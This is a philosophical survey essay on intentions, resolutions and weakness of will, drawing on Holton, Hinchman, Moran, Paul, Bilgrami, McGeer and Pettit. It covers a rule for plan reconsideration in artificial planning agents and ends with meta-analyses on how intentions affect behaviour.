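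As *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) points out, Holton counts a change of plan as weakness only if the person should not have made it, so Lena might accept a large raise without being weak. He originally claimed that this was what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will, but in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, which he wrote with Joshua May, he calls that claim rash. Acting against one's judgement and revising a resolution too readily usually go together, and the ordinary idea seems to include both.

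*Reconsidering Resolutions* objects that temptation can affect the second intention as easily as the first. On Friday Lena may think it was silly to forbid herself to reconsider. A third intention to protect the second would be just as vulnerable. Holton can answer that people also use will-power, which he describes as the effort of refusing to reconsider. That seems to describe what resisting temptation is like, but it means that the effort explains the resistance, rather than the pair of intentions.

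### Trusting an earlier judgement

Hinchman (2014), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, regards the question of how an intention could be rationally stable as central to agency over time. The puzzle is that if Lena's reasons still favour resigning on Friday, she could reach the same conclusion without Sunday's decision, and if they no longer do, it is unclear why she should stick to that decision.

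Hinchman had already proposed an answer in *Receptivity and the Will*. He thinks a person who carries out a decision trusts her earlier judgement. He compares this to learning to dance with an instructor who sets the pace and direction, while the learner still does her own dancing. Someone on a diet similarly has to follow her own earlier lead.

In his main example, you have just started a diet when your mother-in-law serves a splendid cherry pie. You may not have foreseen this when you chose the diet, which gives you a reason to doubt your choice. Or you may have foreseen it and been prepared to be rude to your in-laws, which is also a reason for doubt. But if you deliberate about whether to trust your decision, you have reopened the question and are no longer acting on the decision. Hinchman says you need to be ready to notice signs that your earlier judgement was unreliable, without having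 to look for them. If Lena finds out on Thursday that she misread her bank balance, she should think again, but otherwise she should get on with the letter.

On this account, weakness of will is mistrust that doesn't lead to further deliberation. Lena leaves the letter in her bag, still thinks she should resign, and never asks whether she was wrong. Hinchman finds this more puzzling than Holton's cases of people who reconsider when they shouldn't.

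Hinchman also argues, against Holton, that the strain of resisting temptation doesn't prove that people have a separate power of will. If you are dancing with a man you plan to punch when the music stops, you have to follow his lead until then, which may take all your self-control. Following a decision can be hard in the same way. Hinchman's account seems better at explaining why Lena should reconsider after misreading her bank balance. Holton's is better at explaining why she shouldn't reconsider over the cake, since her judgement on Friday is the one that has become unreliable.

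### Cariani's rule for reopening a question

Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* starts from a design for a planning machine that Bratman developed with David Israel and Martha Pollack. The machine ignores options that conflict with its plans unless an override lets one through. Checking for an override has to take less computation than deliberating, or the machine could deliberate from scratch every time. The check therefore shouldn't have to work out which option is better overall.

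Cariani proposes that an agent should reopen a question when an alternative is much better than its current plan in at least one respect that it can check at almost no cost. If d measures how good an option is in that respect, the agent reconsiders when

d(alternative) − d(current plan) > τ

where τ is a threshold, which can differ from one respect to another.

He distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. For example, you might have train tickets and a hotel booking for a Broadway musical in New York when one of your favourite artists announces a concert near Washington. You may well reconsider, since you can see without effort that you would prefer the concert. After thinking about the tickets and the hotel, you may still keep your plan to go to New York.

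Cariani applies the rule to Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. In one version of the task, which Pollack and Marc Ringuette devised, the agent deliberates by dividing a hole's points by the work involved, measured as the distance to the hole plus twice the distance between the hole and each tile it needs. In the following made-up figures, each hole needs one tile, and the agent reconsiders if it could gain more than 3 points or save more than 4 steps.

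| Hole | Points | Steps to hole | Steps from hole to tile | Value if the agent deliberates | Reopens the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 5 | 8 | 1 | 5 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.5 | |
| New hole A | 9 | 20 | 5 | 9 ÷ (20 + 10) = 0.3 | Yes, for 4 more points |
| New hole B | 7 | 5 | 1 | 7 ÷ (5 + 2) = 1 | No, only 2 more points and 3 fewer steps |

The agent reconsiders if hole A appears but keeps its plan, and it ignores hole B if that appears, although B is worth twice as much as the current target. Cariani accepts that a test requiring little computation will make some mistakes, because a test that always predicted the result of deliberating would make deliberation unnecessary. An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by checking more features of each hole.

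How much stability is useful depends on the surroundings. In simulations on a grid by the computer scientists Kinny and Georgeff, agents that never reconsidered before finishing a task did better when the grid changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast.

When applied to people, the rule works better for raises than for cravings. Lena can see at once that a 20% raise is a large improvement in pay, so she should probably reconsider. But Marta, who is trying to quit smoking, can see just as easily that smoking would always give her more immediate pleasure than not smoking. If her threshold for pleasure were low, she would reconsider quitting at every craving, which Holton thinks resolutions should prevent. She could avoid this by setting the threshold so high that no craving reaches it. We could therefore understand a resolution as a decision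 to raise a threshold before temptation comes.

### The gambler at the table

Sartre's gambler presents a more basic problem. He has sincerely resolved to stop gambling, but when he approaches the tables the next day, he finds that nothing holds him back. He remembers the resolution, but only as an idea and a feeling he once had. For it to help him now, he has to make it again from nothing. If all decisions are like this, it is hard to see how any of them could influence later behaviour.

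Moran thinks the gambler has misunderstood his own resolution. It seems weak to him because he no longer fully stands behind it, yet he wants it to keep him from gambling, like a machine he has switched on. Looking at a resolution as a psychological fact isn't enough to make it seem weak, since other people's resolutions can look very solid. Moran cites Hume's prisoner, who finds his gaoler so inflexible that he would rather work on the stone and iron of his cell than try to persuade the gaoler.

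He then looks to his resolution for reassurance, but its strength depends on how firmly he still holds to his reasons for quitting, such as his debts. By studying the resolution instead of those reasons, he neglects the only thing that could strengthen it. On Moran's reading, a past decision binds a person only while she still endorses it, so she is mistaken to treat it as a force inside her that will act whatever she now thinks. She can always release herself from it, but knowing this gives her no reason to expect that she will.

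Moran seems right about the gambler's mistake, but his reading makes it less clear what yesterday's decision contributes. If the gambler has to reconsider his debts and conclude again that he shouldn't play, he might have reached that conclusion even if he had never resolved anything. *Making Up One's Self* raises the same doubt by claiming that commitments work only if people renew them.

Arbitrary choices help show whether an earlier decision influences later behaviour. Suppose that on Sunday Lena decided to hand in her resignation letter on Friday, though she had no reason to prefer Friday to the following Monday. When Friday comes, her reasons still don't favour either day. If she hands in the letter that morning because she settled on Friday, her decision explains the timing, which her reasons for leaving can't do. She still endorses the plan, in that she could put it off and doesn't.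 But she hasn't chosen the day again, and if she had, she might just as easily have chosen Monday.

Grünbaum's *Memory and Commitment to Do* explains how a decision might last without being made again each time. Someone who stops for lunch while assembling Ikea furniture can go back to it afterwards without asking whether to. Grünbaum argues that this person must have retained his commitment as well as information about what he was doing. He contrasts this person with Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new long-term memories and leaves himself notes. When Shelby reads "Find him and kill him", he can't tell whether this is something he intends to do, something he has already done, or an order for someone else.

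A person with a good memory would still have a milder version of Shelby's problem if she stored her decisions only as inner notes. She would know what she had decided, but would have to consider each time whether to do it. Sartre's gambler is in this position, because he remembers resolving to quit but is no longer resolved. His case shows that a person can lose an intention while remembering that she formed it, but it gives no reason to think decisions normally work this way. Grünbaum's argument is about what planning requires rather than how the brain does it. But cognitive neuroscience does study intentions, often under the name "prospective memory", according to *The will*.

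### Intentions that never lead to action

If a bus killed Lena ten minutes after she decided to resign, her decision would never have affected what she did, but she would still have intended to resign. The permeability condition must therefore concern dispositions rather than actual behaviour. For those ten minutes she would have turned down the parking space if anyone had offered it, just as salt that never touches water would dissolve if it did.

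People who change their minds for good reasons aren't counterexamples either. Suppose Lena's husband loses his job on Monday and she decides to stay. Her intention lasted a day, and she dropped it for a good reason. But if she switched between leaving and staying every ten minutes, with no new information, her friends would say that she hadn't made up her mind. The intention that the bus cut short also lasted ten minutes, but the difference is how little it took to make Lena switch.

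It is less clear whether someone who forgets to act still has the intention. Lena spends Friday dealing with an emergency and remembers her resignation letter only on the train home. If a colleague had asked at noon whether she wasn't supposed to be seeing the boss, she might have jumped up and gone. In that case she still had the intention, and the emergency had kept it out of her mind. If she had instead remembered deciding to resign but had to ask herself whether to do it, she would have lost the intention and kept only the memory of the decision.

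People can fail to act on an intention even while it is fully in mind. For example, a man lies in bed intending to get up now, and doesn't. *On Not Getting Out of Bed* defends the possibility of such cases against John Broome, and argues that the failure can be irrational. The permeability condition can allow that the man intends to get up now, because his intention may still affect him. He might turn off the radio, look for his slippers with one foot and get annoyed with himself. A sceptic could still reply that he only intends to get up soon.

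Repeated weakness is a more serious test. Lena, for example, might decide every Sunday for a year to resign and never do it. If she takes a rewritten letter to work each week, refuses long projects and lies awake on Thursday nights, she seems to have real intentions that she is too frightened to carry out. If her decisions change nothing she does or feels, her friends will reasonably stop calling them decisions long before the year is over. She fails to resign equally often in both cases, so no fixed failure rate can separate weak intentions from no intentions.

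Moran describes how one kind of case can turn into the other. A person tells herself that she is bound to give in eventually, so she may as well do it today, in a controlled way. Each lapse gives her more evidence that she will lapse again. In time her predictions about herself become much more reliable than her decisions, and she has less and less reason to take her decisions seriously.

Hinchman begins from the common intuition that people can act against their judgement on any particular occasion, but not on every occasion. The roles Bratman gives intentions help explain why the same might be true of them. If a creature's "decisions" never settled a question, prompted any preparation or led it to try anything, we would have no reason to call them decisions. This is good support for the weak reading, which says that an agent has intentions only if its decisions can make a difference.

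The strong reading has to account for a single idle intention in someone whose other intentions work normally. Lena's shame on Saturday at having done nothing might be a sign that she had such an intention. But a readiness to feel ashamed is itself a disposition, and she would have acquired it by deciding to resign. Without that disposition, the only evidence of her intention would be her word, and people can be wrong about what they intend. So the strong reading seems defensible if any change in what she is disposed to do, think or feel is enough, but much more doubtful if the change must make her more inclined to resign.

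### What kind of influence counts

A decision can also affect later events through an outside mechanism, which doesn't show that the person's dispositions are permeable. Suppose Lena writes her resignation as an email on Sunday and schedules it for nine o'clock on Friday. On Thursday she decides to stay, but she forgets about the email, and it goes out. Her decision on Sunday made her resign through the scheduled email, although by Friday she no longer intended to.

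Habits are harder to classify. Suppose a man resolves in January to take the stairs to his office, and by May he climbs them without thinking. In June he injures his knee and agrees with his doctor that he should use the lift, but the next morning he starts up the stairs out of habit. He does so because of his January decision, but against what he now intends. His unthinking climbs in May did carry out his intention, provided that hearing about a bad knee would have made him stop or at least think again.

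The permeability condition therefore requires only that a decision work through people's still being settled on the action, so that a good enough reason could unsettle them. They don't have to endorse the decision afresh every time they act on it, which would make them what Hinchman calls "compulsive redeliberators". Staying settled is a weaker kind of endorsement than the gambler thought he needed, since a person can give it just by leaving the question closed when she could have reopened it. If Lena had kept to her decision, and had remembered the email at five to nine on Friday and let it go out, she would have resigned intentionally without doing anything more.

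## Stated commitments and actual dispositions

On Monday, Lena tells her friend Nadia that she will resign on Friday. Lena has carried out only about half of the plans she has told Nadia about before. Nadia may reasonably doubt that Lena will resign, but it would be odd for her to reply that Lena doesn't intend to. She would need a special reason to say that, such as having seen Lena sign up an hour earlier for next year's planning committee.

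Victoria McGeer writes in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* that people presume a sane and sincere speaker is right about her own attitudes. Others can overturn this presumption by pointing to her behaviour, but they then have to explain how she came to be wrong. One traditional explanation for this authority is that people are better placed than anyone else to observe their own minds. Richard Moran, Akeel Bilgrami, McGeer and Philip Pettit all reject this explanation, but disagree about how closely a person's statements about herself have to fit what she is disposed to do.

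### Avowing an attitude and attributing it

Moran distinguishes avowing an attitude from attributing it to oneself. Suppose someone asks whether I believe it will rain. I avow the belief if I answer by thinking about the weather, and I attribute it to myself if I answer from evidence that anyone else could use, such as noticing that I have picked up my umbrella.

He imagines a woman in therapy who learns that she feels betrayed by a man. She accepts this because it explains so much of what she thinks and does, but when she thinks about him, she can't find anything he did that supports the feeling. If a friend convinced her that he had done nothing wrong, she could reply that this has no bearing on whether she feels betrayed. Her report of the feeling is accurate, but it doesn't express her own judgment of how he treated her.

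More information about herself wouldn't help her. Moran supposes that someone could know her own attitudes immediately, without error, and in a way nobody else could. If her views about the man still made no difference to her feeling, she would be like a mind-reader reading her own mind. He concludes that first-person authority has two parts. The speaker doesn't need evidence about herself, and she endorses the attitude. When she says she feels betrayed, she therefore also claims that the man betrayed her.

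On this account, Lena can tell Nadia what she intends because she has reached a conclusion about what to do. Moran thinks that if her conclusion did not settle what she intended, it would be unclear why anyone should call her reasoning deliberation.

However, someone who avows an intention must still consider the evidence about whether he will carry it out. Anscombe's man who says he is going to bed at midnight can't agree that he never keeps such resolutions and then calmly repeat his statement. Moran says the man has to answer for the prediction as well as the plan.

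Moran therefore opposes Georges Rey's proposal that people have two kinds of belief, "avowed" ones that they express and "central" ones that explain their behaviour. Rey compares them to the two stones that people call jade. Moran objects that a self-deceived person would then have no conflict to resolve, since her two beliefs would be different kinds of thing and there could be nothing wrong with either. Avowing a belief is also behaviour, so it is part of the evidence about which beliefs explain what she does.

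### Knowing an intention by deciding

Paul (2012), in *How we know what we intend*, thinks Moran's account suits belief better than intention. A runner who takes the right fork on an unfamiliar trail knows which way she intends to go, though she has no reason to prefer it. A drinker may conclude that he should stay home for the sake of his health, his job and his family, and still know that he intends to go out and get drunk. If he tried to work out his intention by considering what he ought to do, he would get it wrong.

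Paul proposes instead that people can know what they intend by deciding. When Lena decides to resign, she consciously takes on the tasks of finding the means, avoiding anything incompatible with resigning, and acting when the time comes. She normally knows what she has decided, at least as she described it to herself, but she may not realise that in deciding to resign she has also decided to lose her bonus. Vierkant gives a similar account, in which a person comes to know her intentions by making up her mind, without observing her behaviour.

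Memory can preserve this knowledge. Paul imagines finding that she plans to build a squirrel house. She can see good reasons for and against it, and no longer knows why she chose to. If she remembers deciding, she may trust the decision and keep the plan. If she doesn't, the plan will start to seem alien, and she could reasonably reconsider it.

She also argues that decisions settle what people intend more reliably than judgements settle what they believe. An orchestra director may sincerely judge that women and men have equal musical talent, yet hire many more men than he would if he couldn't see the candidates. Someone else may judge that tipping well is right, yet never do it. Their conduct suggests that they never really believed what they judged, because believing something largely means letting it guide what one thinks and does.

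If Lena doesn't resign, that is much weaker evidence that she never intended to. She may have changed her mind or put it off. People usually have several reasonable options, so they can switch between them without learning anything new. The orchestra director can't explain his hiring this way, because he has had no new evidence about musical talent that could have changed his belief.

Paul allows some exceptions. In her example, Anna thinks about her reputation and her children and decides to end her affair with V. But she loves V and dislikes her life with her husband so much that she will not even try to leave V. Anna believes she intends to end the affair, but Paul thinks she is wrong. If deciding means forming an intention, Anna only seemed to decide.

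This argument makes it hard to prove that an intention was missing, but it doesn't show that one was present. Some people who seem to change their minds an hour after a decision may be like Anna. The argument is most convincing for ordinary decisions that no strong motive opposes, such as which fork to take. It is less convincing for Marta's decision to quit smoking, which a strong motive always opposes.

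Paul also says a decision can produce an intention even if it never affects anything the person later does. This is compatible with the permeability condition, which concerns what people are disposed to do. It is also why Anna is an exception. She lacks the intention because of her motives when she made the decision, whatever happens afterwards.

### Commitments that survive failure

Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, loosens the connection between attitudes and conduct much further. He thinks words such as "desire" are ambiguous. A desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition, or the thought that one ought to smoke, which he calls a commitment. A person can have both, but they are two separate states.

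If Marta never smoked after dinner, even with cigarettes on the table and nothing to stop her, we would doubt that she was disposed to smoke then. But if she is committed to not smoking and smokes a cigarette, she may still have that commitment. It requires her to accept criticism when she notices the lapse and to try to do better, perhaps by developing new habits. Bilgrami applies this account of commitment to beliefs and desires, but it extends easily to resolutions like Marta's.

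Bilgrami argues that such commitments can't simply be dispositions. Someone can list all her dispositions to do something and still sensibly ask whether she ought to do it. If having the commitment meant having the dispositions, her question would be as trivial as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. An opponent might reply that scientists could discover that the two are identical, as they discovered that water is H2O. Bilgrami answers that a person could deny this identity without contradicting herself, so the word for the commitment must have a meaning of its own. If the opponent explains that meaning in terms of dispositions, the original question arises again.

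The argument gives a good reason to distinguish what Marta ought to do from what she tends to do, but it doesn't show that every intention is a kind of "ought". Paul's drinker intends to go out although he thinks he ought to stay in. Bilgrami's account therefore fits resolutions better than it fits intentions in general.

Bilgrami's main example is a person who sincerely says she believes she is healthy, while her friends can see that she is anxious about her health. Bilgrami thinks she does believe she is healthy but also believes, without knowing it, that she may be ill. He rejects the simplest explanation, which is that she is wrong about what she believes. Her statement is sincere only if she would accept criticism for her anxious behaviour if she noticed it, and would try to do better. These are also the conditions for having the commitment she states, so on his view a sincere statement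 of a commitment can't be false.

Bilgrami, like Rey, divides attitudes into two kinds, but on his view a commitment requires a person to bring her dispositions into line with it. If her conduct doesn't fit her commitment, she is failing by her own standard, so the two still conflict. Moran's objection to Rey therefore doesn't seem to apply to Bilgrami.

This kind of authority is secure because it guarantees so little. Nadia could accept that Lena's "I will" is beyond doubt and learn only that Lena will accept criticism if she doesn't resign. Still, Bilgrami allows that a readiness to try harder may itself be a disposition, though not the same one as a disposition to do the intended act. If Marta shrugged off every cigarette and changed nothing, she would have no commitment to quit, and she would be insincere in saying that she was quitting.

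Anna may pass this test. If a friend reproached her for going back to V, she might agree and resolve to do better, even though she was never going to try to leave him. She would then have a commitment to end the affair without intending to. This is a reason to distinguish commitments from intentions when someone's words and conduct don't match.

### Living up to what one says

McGeer argues that people have authority over their own minds because they can make what they say about themselves come true. We rely on one another's statements about our attitudes to explain and predict what we do, so we hold one another to them, and children learn to hold themselves to them too. When Lena says that she is leaving, she commits herself to behaving like someone who is leaving. If she then volunteers for a two-year project, Nadia can ask for an explanation. Lena can withdraw from the project, apologise,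 or take back what she said. She doesn't lose her authority by getting something wrong, as long as she can make her words and actions consistent again.

McGeer thinks Moran asks too much of deliberation. For Moran, a person whose reasoning is working properly has nothing further to do once she has reached a conclusion. If she has to produce the attitude in herself by training, taking drugs or putting herself in a situation that will force it on her, she is inflicting it on herself. McGeer replies that a person can reach a conclusion without yet having all the dispositions that go with it. For example, a novice pilot knows that she should trust her instruments when her bodily sensations conflict with them, but she may fail to do so under stress. A warning buzzer that helps her trust them is helping her act on her own conclusion.

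McGeer's other example is Mr Farebrother, a clergyman in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. He secretly loves Mary Garth, but he has helped Fred Vincy win Mary's promise to marry him if he reforms. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to say nothing and let Fred lose her. Instead he warns Fred and confesses the temptation, partly because he thinks telling Fred is the best way to hold himself to his intention. McGeer sees this as a moral achievement rather than a breakdown of his agency. She admits that a person who studies his own weaknesses too much may lose the nerve to decide anything.

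Unlike Lena's scheduled email, Farebrother's confession works by keeping him settled on helping Fred. He could still change his mind if he learned that Fred was cruel to Mary, so his dispositions are permeable, although his reasoning alone might not have changed them. McGeer seems right that an attitude people form with the help of such methods can be no less their own.

But living up to a statement doesn't always make it true. A man who tells his colleagues that he loves opera may go every month to avoid embarrassment and be bored each time. This is less of a problem for intentions. If a woman says she will go to the opera, and because she said so she buys a ticket and keeps the evening free, she has most of what an intention requires.

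### Answering for what one says

Pettit developed parts of his account with McGeer, and he too thinks people make up their minds by regulating them. Townsend's *Groups with minds of their own making* describes three ways people can do this: by reasoning about whether their beliefs are consistent and well supported, by looking for more evidence, or by using self-control. Someone who concludes that eating meat is wrong but finds the conviction slipping away might use self-control by shopping only in meat-free stores.

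Pettit argues in *Making Up Your Mind* (2016) that people could not use language to communicate their attitudes unless they generally believed what they carefully assented to. This lets a person find out what she believes by seeing what she would assent to. The claim holds only if other things are equal, and Paul's example of the orchestra director suggests that they often aren't.

The part of Pettit's account that bears most on Lena's "I will" concerns the excuses that speakers give up. Lena could report that she seems to intend to resign, avow the intention, or pledge to carry it out. If she doesn't resign, these excuses are open to her:

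| What Lena did | "I was misled about my own mind" | "I changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the intention | Yes | Yes |
| Avowed it | No | Yes |
| Pledged it | No | No |

Speakers give up excuses because it makes them more credible. Lena's sister, who has offered to lend her money, can see that Lena is taking a risk by promising, so she has good reason to prefer a promise to a report. But a promise is good evidence only if Lena would mind breaking it and has a fair idea of her chances of keeping it. Marta might stake her reputation on quitting and still misjudge how hard it will be.

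Townsend objects that describing people as regulating their attitudes doesn't adequately capture how they understand themselves from the first-person perspective, and prefers Moran's view. But that description does help to explain how a speaker can be answerable for attitudes that don't belong to any one person. Pettit thinks that a company can avow and promise through its spokesperson. If she announces that an office will stay open and it then closes, she can't excuse the company by saying that she misread the evidence about what it intended. She has to offer another excuse, apologise on its behalf, or resign.

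A group can also make inconsistent statements even when each member is consistent. Suppose three partners vote on whether they must cut costs, whether they should close an office if and only if they must cut costs, and whether they should close the office.

| | Must we cut costs? | Close it if and only if we must? | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner | Yes | No | No |
| Second partner | No | Yes | No |
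| Third partner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm announced all three majority views, it would contradict itself even if every partner were sincere. Pettit's solution is for the partners to look at the results before adopting them and revise at least one. The example shows that a speaker can be publicly answerable for a position that nobody has yet settled. Pettit has since given conversation an even larger role. *Philip Pettit's When Minds Converse* (O'Madagain 2026) describes Pettit's latest book as a thought experiment about whether the ability to converse could explain the origins of the capacities that distinguish human minds.

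### Unconscious motives and ordinary evidence

The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear objects to Moran that a person can sincerely avow an attitude without changing her unconscious motives. Those motives may even shape the avowal. Lena might say that she is leaving for her career, and give good reasons, while her main motive is an old wish to disappoint her father.

McGeer finds a similar danger in another character from *Middlemarch*, the banker Nicholas Bulstrode. He weighs everything he does by whether it serves God, and he acts on his conclusions without any struggle. But an immense need to feel important, which he doesn't recognise, controls his deliberation and leads him to see himself as God's chosen instrument. This lets him justify handling stolen goods and, eventually, something close to murder.

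Moran can reply that he never treats avowals as proof that someone knows her own motives. He points out that psychoanalysts don't begin by taking a patient's word for what she feels. They also distinguish a patient who merely accepts an interpretation from one who has worked through it, so that it affects the rest of her mental life. On his view, successful treatment ends with the patient able to avow the attitude herself.

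This reply gives avowal a place in recovery, but a patient or her analyst can't use it to judge when an avowal has gone deep enough. Lear's objection therefore limits what Nadia can learn from Lena, particularly about why Lena wants to leave. It casts less doubt on Lena's authority about whether she intends to leave, since people can intend something for reasons they don't understand. The objection would matter on Friday if a hidden motive inclined her to stay.

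Quassim Cassam objects that philosophers describe an ideally rational being, while real people often discover their own attitudes from evidence. Lena might have realised that she wanted to leave when she noticed she had been reading job advertisements every lunchtime. If she had considered only whether leaving would be a good idea, she might have missed how much she wanted to.

Moran and Paul both accept that people learn about themselves in this way. Paul says that people sometimes try to treat a question as open and discover that they have already settled it. *First-Personal Self-Knowledge* also grants that people know a great deal about themselves from the outside. But it doubts that first-personal self-knowledge comes from following any procedure for finding things out, and it criticises both Moran and those who compare self-knowledge to perception.

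Cassam seems right about long-standing desires, fears and character traits, which a person can't settle by deciding. His objection is weaker for new intentions. Someone who hasn't made up her mind has no intention yet to find evidence of, so she can answer the question of what she intends by deciding. But her answer shows only what she intends from then on. If Nadia asked whether Lena had really intended to resign last spring, Lena would have to rely on memory and on what she did at the time.

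### Matching and influence

Moran imagines a woman who observes her own mind perfectly and so could predict everything she was going to do. Her statements would always match her conduct, yet her thoughts about what to do might have no effect on it. An invented numerical example shows how much matching and influence can differ.

Suppose a hundred people in Group A work at a remote site and have all decided to eat in the canteen today. Ninety do, but ninety would have eaten there even if they had all decided not to, because there is nowhere else to buy food. A hundred people in Group B have decided to go swimming after work, and sixty go. If they had decided not to, only ten would have gone, perhaps because a friend persuaded them.

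| | Act after deciding to | Would act after deciding not to | Difference the decision makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (invented) | 90% | 90% | 0 percentage points |
| Group B (invented) | 60% | 10% | 50 percentage points |

The first column measures whether people's actions matched what they said they would do, and the last measures how much their decisions influenced their actions. Group A's members were more likely to do what they said, but it was Group B's decisions that made a difference, even though 40% of its members failed to do what they had decided.

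Group A's behaviour matches its decisions better than Group B's only because everyone in Group A decided to eat in the canteen. If half of each group had decided against it, 90% of those in Group A who decided to eat there and 10% of those who decided against would have done as they decided, an average of 50%. In Group B, the figures would have been 60% and 90%, an average of 75%.

Influence is harder to measure because nobody can watch the same person on the same day after deciding one way and after deciding the other. Comparing people who decided to swim with people who decided not to isn't enough, since the first group probably likes swimming more. The average effect can also be zero because opposite effects cancel out. For example, a decision might bring five people to the canteen who would otherwise have stayed away, and put off five who would otherwise have gone.

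A large difference doesn't prove that people's dispositions are permeable either, since a decision can also work through an outside mechanism, as Lena's scheduled email did. We would have to find out whether the swimmers had packed their things and turned down other invitations because they were going swimming.

### Why someone might not do what she said

Suppose that Friday passes and Lena doesn't resign, although nothing stopped her and she didn't forget. There are at least five possible explanations.

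| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Lena knew on Monday that she didn't intend to resign | She told someone else that she was staying, or stood to gain from Nadia's believing her |
| Ignorance of herself | She was wrong about her own attitudes | Her earlier conduct fits a different attitude, and she is surprised when someone points this out |
| Weakness of will | She intended to resign but acted against her judgement, or gave up her resolution without good reason | She prepared, hesitated and blames herself |
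| Change of mind | She reconsidered and settled on staying | Her preparations stop at a definite point, and she starts making plans to stay |
| No intention formed | She hoped to resign, or thought it would be best, but never settled on it | She made no preparations and was still comparing the options all week |

These explanations can overlap. Anna is ignorant of herself because she thinks she has formed an intention when she hasn't. If Lena gave up her resolution because of the cake in the office, she changed her mind and was also weak. Whether to call this weakness depends on whether she had a good reason to change her mind, and observing her more closely wouldn't settle that.

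A test before Friday would be more informative than the failure. On Tuesday, Nadia could offer Lena a cheap season ticket for the train to work. If Lena refuses because she won't be working there, she probably intends to resign. If she accepts without hesitation, Nadia could remind her of what she said on Monday. If Lena had forgotten her intention, she would probably hand the ticket back. If she had changed her mind, she could say when and why. If she had never settled the question, she might start weighing up the job again.

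An insincere speaker could imitate any of these responses, and could also pass Bilgrami's test by pretending to accept criticism, so it helps to look at what Lena does when nobody she wants to impress will find out. An apology takes little effort, but if Lena books another meeting with her boss and asks Nadia to walk her to the door, she is more likely to have meant what she said.

The explanation also affects whether Nadia can fairly resent what Lena did. Bilgrami holds that people can't justifiably resent someone for acting on an attitude she doesn't know she has. Krista Lawlor, reviewing his book, replies that if a self-deceived person harms someone out of spite, we blame her for the spite as well as for not knowing what harm she causes. Lawlor's view is closer to how people ordinarily react, but Bilgrami accepts that they react this way and denies only that the reaction is justified.

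Lena's own account on Saturday may not do much to settle whether she had intended to resign. She would probably rather say that she had changed her mind than that she had been afraid, and she may have come to believe that she did change her mind. A message she sent on Wednesday asking a colleague how to word a resignation letter would be better evidence that she had intended to resign.

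## Experiments on how people's intentions affect what they do

Lena's friends can only guess how much difference her decision made, but psychologists can compare groups of people. They try to change the intentions of a randomly chosen group, then check whether that group behaves differently from the rest. Most of these experiments bear on the permeability condition. The results of those that bear on the deliberation condition are harder to interpret.

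### Correlations between intention and behaviour

Psychologists usually measure an intention by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement such as "I intend to exercise five times a week". Prestwich (2015) describes an analysis of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for an average of 28% of the variation in later behaviour. McDermott (2016) gives the same result as a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

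Many people who intend to exercise next month also exercised last month, and might have carried on whatever they decided. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, combine six meta-analyses and find a correlation of 0.42 between intention and behaviour across 465 studies. In the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation falls to 0.22, so intentions explain only about 5% of the variation that past behaviour leaves unexplained.

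This correction may subtract too much. If a woman decided in January to swim every week and has done so since, her past swimming is a result of her intention, but the correction subtracts it. Correlations can't show how much of her swimming her decision caused.

### Changing intentions by experiment

Conner and Norman describe an experiment in which researchers sent messages against binge drinking to randomly chosen students about a month before they started university. These students had weaker intentions to binge drink than the others. Over their first six months at university, they reported drinking less and bingeing less often, and the change in their intentions statistically accounted for much of the difference.

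In *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experiments that assigned people at random, succeeded in strengthening the relevant intentions and then measured behaviour. They expressed the results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

On average, the experiments changed intentions by a d of 0.66 and behaviour by a d of 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention to act than about 75% of untreated people, but acted more than about 64% of them. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* says that statistical simulations also suggest that changing people's intentions doesn't guarantee a change in what they do.

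Conner and Norman compare this result with those of two later meta-analyses, one by Rhodes and Dickau in 2012 and one by McDermott. They also compare it with 15 experiments that Webb and Sheeran analysed separately because those experiments had not significantly changed intentions.

| Experiments | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on many kinds of behaviour (Webb and Sheeran) | 0.66 | 0.36 |
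| 15 that did not significantly change intentions (Webb and Sheeran) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 11 on physical activity (Rhodes and Dickau) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 25 on physical activity or healthy eating (McDermott) | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The later results don't overturn the original one, but Rhodes and Dickau's much smaller figure suggests it is harder to get people to exercise than to get them to intend to. The 15 unsuccessful experiments are more of a problem. They changed behaviour by 0.20 while hardly changing intentions, so some of the 0.36 in the main group probably didn't come from intentions either.

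Researchers can't assign an intention at random. They can only assign something meant to change intentions, such as a leaflet, a reward or a training session, and this may also change behaviour in other ways. A leaflet about fruit, for example, might make people more confident about cooking it or just remind them to buy some. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, by Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, gathered 193 randomised tests of ways to change people's attitudes to a behaviour, their beliefs about what others expect of them, or their confidence that they can do it. Conner and Norman report later results from this work, in which changing attitudes by 0.47 changed intentions by 0.48 and behaviour by 0.38, but the change in intentions explained only part of the change in behaviour.

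There is still good evidence that intentions cause some of the change in behaviour. Among Webb and Sheeran's experiments, those that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. The effects on behaviour were smaller where people had little control over it or were likely to act out of habit, as one would expect if intentions produced some of the effect. The effects were also typically larger when researchers measured behaviour objectively than when they relied on participants' own reports, so participants weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

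Stable intentions also predict behaviour better than unstable ones. In a study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 for people with relatively unstable ones. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because people who change their minds after telling a researcher their intentions should no longer act on what they said.

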